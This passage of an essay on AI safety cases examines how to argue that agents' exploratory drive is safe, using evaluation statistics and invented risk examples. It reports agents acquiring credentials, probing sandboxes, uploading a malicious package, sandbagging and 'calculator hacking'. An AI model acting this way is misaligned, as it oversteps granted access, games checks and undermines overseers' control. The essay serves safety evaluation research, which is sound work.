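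## What each classification does to a safety case

A developer whose model has crossed a threshold still has to make a safety case for it. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. Classifying exploratory drive as a capability or a disposition affects which arguments a developer can make and what evidence would refute them.

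### Cannot, or will not

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain four kinds of argument by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk (inability), a prisoner in jail (control), or someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security company may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, control means restrictions such as monitoring or a sandbox, and deference means trusting the judgement of a credible AI adviser.

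Trustworthiness arguments are about the model's disposition. The developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but argues that it won't, or will do so rarely enough. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model would fail even if it tried.

Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as potentially strong but expected them to stop working as models improved, because a model that could automate half of an economy's intellectual work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. Inability arguments about cyberattacks no longer work for OpenAI's Astra. Developers of the strongest models therefore depend more on control and disposition, though inability arguments remain useful for weaker models and other kinds of harm.

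### When the agent never looked

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim down into risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, to test whether the model could raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model scores below the threshold and the tasks are good proxies, the developer concludes that it can't provide that much help.

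Exploring is part of such tasks, which may require finding the file that contains a flaw. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument in which the system can't cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". An agent that never explored has barely attempted the task, so its failure hardly supports that claim. The invented model in the attack exercise scored 15%, but 70% when told to explore, so the 15% score would be poor evidence of inability.

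Goemans and colleagues guard against relying on such runs by requiring a separate claim that evaluators did not under-elicit the model. They consider two causes of under-elicitation: evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. An agent that explores only when told to falls under the first cause, and an agent that searches less to appear weak falls under the second. To rule out lack of effort, evaluators follow METR's method of fixing spurious failures on practice tasks and stop only when further work brings little gain.

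Fine-tuning provides the strongest evidence of inability, but only if the training examples show the right behaviour. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on demonstrations by people who can do the task. If the model still fails, it probably can't succeed with the strategies demonstrated, so the demonstrations should include looking around before acting. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence because that method doesn't directly encourage intelligent exploration. If an agent never opens the settings file, it never earns the reward for using its contents, so training can't reinforce that behaviour.

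Evaluators making an inability argument can also test for the wrong ability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines an example safety case that includes the argument that a model can't cause harm by scheming if it lacks stealth and situational awareness. The paper objects that this doesn't show that every route to harm requires both. An agent that openly reads a colleague's credentials, for example, needs neither. The full safety case fills this gap with an analysis of each route and additional controls.

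### How developers combine the arguments

In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions, which is a claim about disposition. It also argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, likewise pairs an assessment of the model's alignment with a claim that the model cannot undermine that assessment.

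The disposition argument depends on an inability argument, because good behaviour in tests means little if the model can fake it. Exploration is relevant to both arguments. An agent that is good at studying its surroundings can learn how people test and monitor it, as AISI's agent did when researchers told it to investigate its sandbox. A single safety case therefore requires both prompted and unprompted tests of exploration.

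These reports also describe models gathering information without being asked. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a passage about Opus 4.6's "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal use. Anthropic still rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. AISI attributed its own July incident mainly to persistence on a difficult task, so the earlier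 reports probably gave too little weight to this tendency.

Outside reviewers have questioned the evidence about disposition. METR thought the pilot report's conclusions about propensity might be overconfident, partly because of evaluation awareness. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed with the overall rating but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident in the rating because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to release a model.

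### Evidence from settings like deployment

A disposition argument has to show that the model behaves well across a wide range of tests and will continue to do so once deployed. Clymer and colleagues identify two main threats to this argument: rare inputs that never came up in testing, and systematic differences between testing and deployment. For example, deployment may give the model more options. An agent that stays within scope in a folder of six files may behave differently on a company network with thousands. Developers can reduce this risk by widening access gradually and watching for rising rates of bad behaviour.

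They can also imitate deployment before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the new model's rate of misbehavior in these replies as a forecast and compared it with the rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

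The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating first found in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and later found it in 35.2. On their main measure, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the rates would stay the same, though they did better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in these tests as in real traffic, which addresses one of METR's concerns.

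This method is harder to apply to exploring, because what an agent explores depends on which files exist and what each command returns. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including differences in tools. Their main forecasts excluded traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, though they had some success simulating tools for agents used inside the company. Until someone tests forecasts of exploring against real use, a fivefold margin taken from chat conversations may be too small.

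### What a clean test can support

Suppose an agent never leaves the scope of its task in 300 independent runs. If its true rate of doing so is p, the chance of a clean result in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 runs, the bound is 0.99%. Drug-safety specialists use the approximation 3/n, called the rule of three, when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the absence of a side effect in a trial doesn't mean the drug never causes it.

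| Runs without an event | 95% upper bound | Events this allows in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | about 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | about 10 |

A result of 300 clean runs is consistent with a true rate of zero, but also with nearly 10,000 events in a million sessions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would still produce a clean result on a 520-prompt benchmark 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% of the time if the true rate were 1%. A few hundred runs would therefore easily reveal common behaviour, such as the habit found in PrivacyPeek, where every agent gathered more than it needed in at least 6% of cases. They would reveal very little about rare behaviour, such as a one-in-100,000 tendency to break into another company's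 systems.

The runs must also be independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, the repetitions will probably resemble one another. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 runs are worth only about 158 independent ones and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. Missing opportunities weaken the result in a similar way. If only 60 of the runs included anything outside scope that the agent could have opened, the bound for such occasions is about 4.9%.

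Kaur adds that a clean test result does not establish an upper limit on harm in deployment unless the evaluator can justify an assumption linking the two. The evaluator can check that the test detects the problem by running it on a model known to have it. For exploring, this might be a model trained to gather credentials. If the test seldom catches that model, a clean result for another model is weak evidence that it lacks the problem.

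A clean count also covers only the behaviours that graders know to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the chance that the next run will contain a new kind of failure. The method builds on the Good-Turing estimator of 1953, which in its simplest form divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 300 runs include three kinds of out-of-scope exploring that each occurred once, the estimated chance that the next run will show a new kind is about 1%. An evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary bound and stops when it looks good may be stopping on a lucky result, so the paper's bound is designed to remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

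Another approach measures how close the model comes to misbehaving. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to a larger deployment. This could help with an agent that nearly opens forbidden files on a few tasks, but the extrapolation depends on the test queries resembling those in later use.

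### Four steps from looking to harm

Developers can also split the risk into steps and estimate each one:

P(harm) = P(looks) × P(finds, if it looks) × P(uses, if it finds) × P(succeeds, if it uses)

Here, looking means searching outside the scope of the task, finding means coming across a working login, and succeeding means causing harm with it. A developer who measures each step in a separate test and multiplies the averages can badly underestimate the risk. For example, agents often ignored useful information in the planted-answer tests, so the chance of using the login may seem low enough to make the product very small.

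In this invented example, 90% of an agent's tasks are routine and 10% are blocked, meaning that the permitted route doesn't work.

| Step | Routine tasks | Blocked tasks | Average over all tasks | Among runs that reach the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Finds | 10% | 50% | 14% | 37.6% |
| Uses | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 18.4% |
| Succeeds | 10% | 50% | 14% | 49.8% |
| Harmful events in a million sessions | 2 per million | 20,000 per million | 33 | 2,002 |

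Multiplying the averages predicts 33 harmful events in a million sessions, but the correct total is about 2,000. The steps are correlated, because in the tasks that make the agent look, it is also more likely to find a login, use it and succeed. Routine tasks pull down the averages for the later steps, but the agent seldom reaches those steps in routine tasks.

The last column avoids the error by measuring each step only in the runs that reached it. The error arises when an evaluator makes the agent look in every task to measure finding, then hands it a login in every task to measure use. Those tests weight routine and blocked tasks by their share of all tasks, instead of their share of the runs that would reach each step unprompted. Evaluators can still use separate tests if they multiply the rates within each type of task before averaging across types. If an agent looks most often where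 there is least to find, multiplying averages will instead overestimate the risk.

Estimating the risk over a whole deployment adds a further complication. If each of n sessions had an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Clymer and colleagues call this naive, partly because developers respond when they catch a failed attempt. Suppose a developer withdraws the model as soon as it catches one, and attempts continue until then or until one succeeds. The chance that a success comes first is

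P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and an 18% chance of detection, the agent has a 10% chance of succeeding before it is detected. Wider exploration could raise both per-attempt chances, since it gives the agent more to work with and monitors more to notice. But an agent may learn from attempts that nobody catches. In the AISI incident, later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind.

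### Limiting what the agent can reach

Restricting an agent's access helps whether exploratory drive is a capability or a disposition. Even a thorough search will find less if administrators remove unneeded credentials, limit the agent to the systems its task requires, and separate its network from others.

In the invented example, suppose such limits cut the chance of finding a login in blocked tasks from 50% to 1%. The expected number of harmful events in a million sessions falls from about 2,000 to 40. If the agent always looked in blocked tasks, it would fall from about 5,000 to 100. The reduction is 50-fold in both cases, so the developer doesn't have to settle how much of the agent's exploring comes from skill and how much from inclination.

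In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is a control argument, and it needs its own evidence. The developer has to show that the limits work even when an agent searches hard. In the incidents Anthropic reviewed, a misconfiguration had connected the agents to the internet. Anthropic found that in one case Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository, while repeatedly stating that it believed it was in a simulation. A safety case that relied on the written description of that test environment would have been wrong about what the agent could reach.

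Limits can also backfire if they block the official route. In tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents took forbidden shortcuts much more often when that route was blocked. Administrators should therefore keep a permitted way to do the work, or at least a way for the agent to report that it is stuck. They also need control of the environment to set limits at all. A developer can restrict agents on its own systems but has less control over customers who connect the model to their own tools.

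### A different assumption for each threat

A developer can use different classifications for different risks in the same safety case. For misuse, the developer can assume that the model explores as much as it is able to, because an attacker can tell it to search. For harm that nobody asked for, the developer can use how often the model explores in realistic work, plus a margin for error.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers the means, motive and opportunity of AI agents inside companies to judge whether they could start running without human knowledge or permission. Means are close to capability and motive is close to disposition, while opportunity depends on whether safeguards would stop the agents.

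For blocked tasks in the invented example, the misuse calculation sets the chances of looking for a login and using it to 100%, because the attacker orders both. If the model finds a login half the time and it works for the attacker half the time, the model succeeds in 25% of attempts, before any further elicitation. The developer therefore can't claim inability and needs safeguards against misuse. The unprompted calculation starts from the measured 2,000 events in a million sessions. A fivefold margin, the upper end of the usual error in Williams and colleagues' forecasts, raises this to 10,000. The limits on access would reduce that to 200. Whether 200 events are acceptable depends on the harm, since 200 needless readings of a colleague's file are much less serious than 200 break-ins.

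This mixed approach takes more work than either argument alone. The developer has to elicit the model's best exploring, then run a much larger set of tests in which nobody prompts it to explore, and repeat those unprompted tests when instructions, tools or access change. The work is harder for outside evaluators, who usually lack private records of how people use the model. Williams and colleagues found that public chat data gave weaker but still useful forecasts, though such data contain little of the file and network activity that matters for exploring.

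Goemans and colleagues would probably object to the precision. They chose a qualitative limit for their template because they thought tying test results to a numerical risk threshold would suggest more rigour than evaluators could yet provide. A fivefold margin has the same problem, since the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The numbers are still useful for comparing safeguards and finding which step contributes most to the risk, but they are a poor basis for declaring a model safe when it falls just under a limit.

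A more cautious developer could assume the worst for both threats. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* supports treating the model as misaligned and not using its good behaviour as evidence of safety. This is sensible where a single event would be catastrophic, because no feasible number of runs without the event could show that it is rare enough. For less severe harm, this approach discards relevant information. A model that almost never reads unneeded files would require the same restrictions as one that does so in half its tasks, and users would lose useful work for little gain in safety.

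The division between misuse and unprompted harm also leaves out well-meaning users who push an agent hard. Someone who tells it to keep going until the backup works hasn't asked it to read Dana's credentials, but the instruction may make it more likely to do so. A mode that pushed agents in this way increased unsafe behaviour in the pilot by Jha and colleagues. The tests used to measure the rate should therefore include such instructions in realistic proportions. The developer should also report the rate under them separately, since some customers may use them all the time.

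Developers also have an incentive to choose a small margin and easy tasks. Clymer and colleagues suggest having outside experts write an opposing "risk case" for regulators to read alongside the safety case. Those experts could look for the ordinary instruction, scaffold or type of task that raises the unprompted rate of exploring the most. If they found one that raised it by more than the developer's margin, the developer would have to widen the margin, restrict the agent's access or rule out that use.
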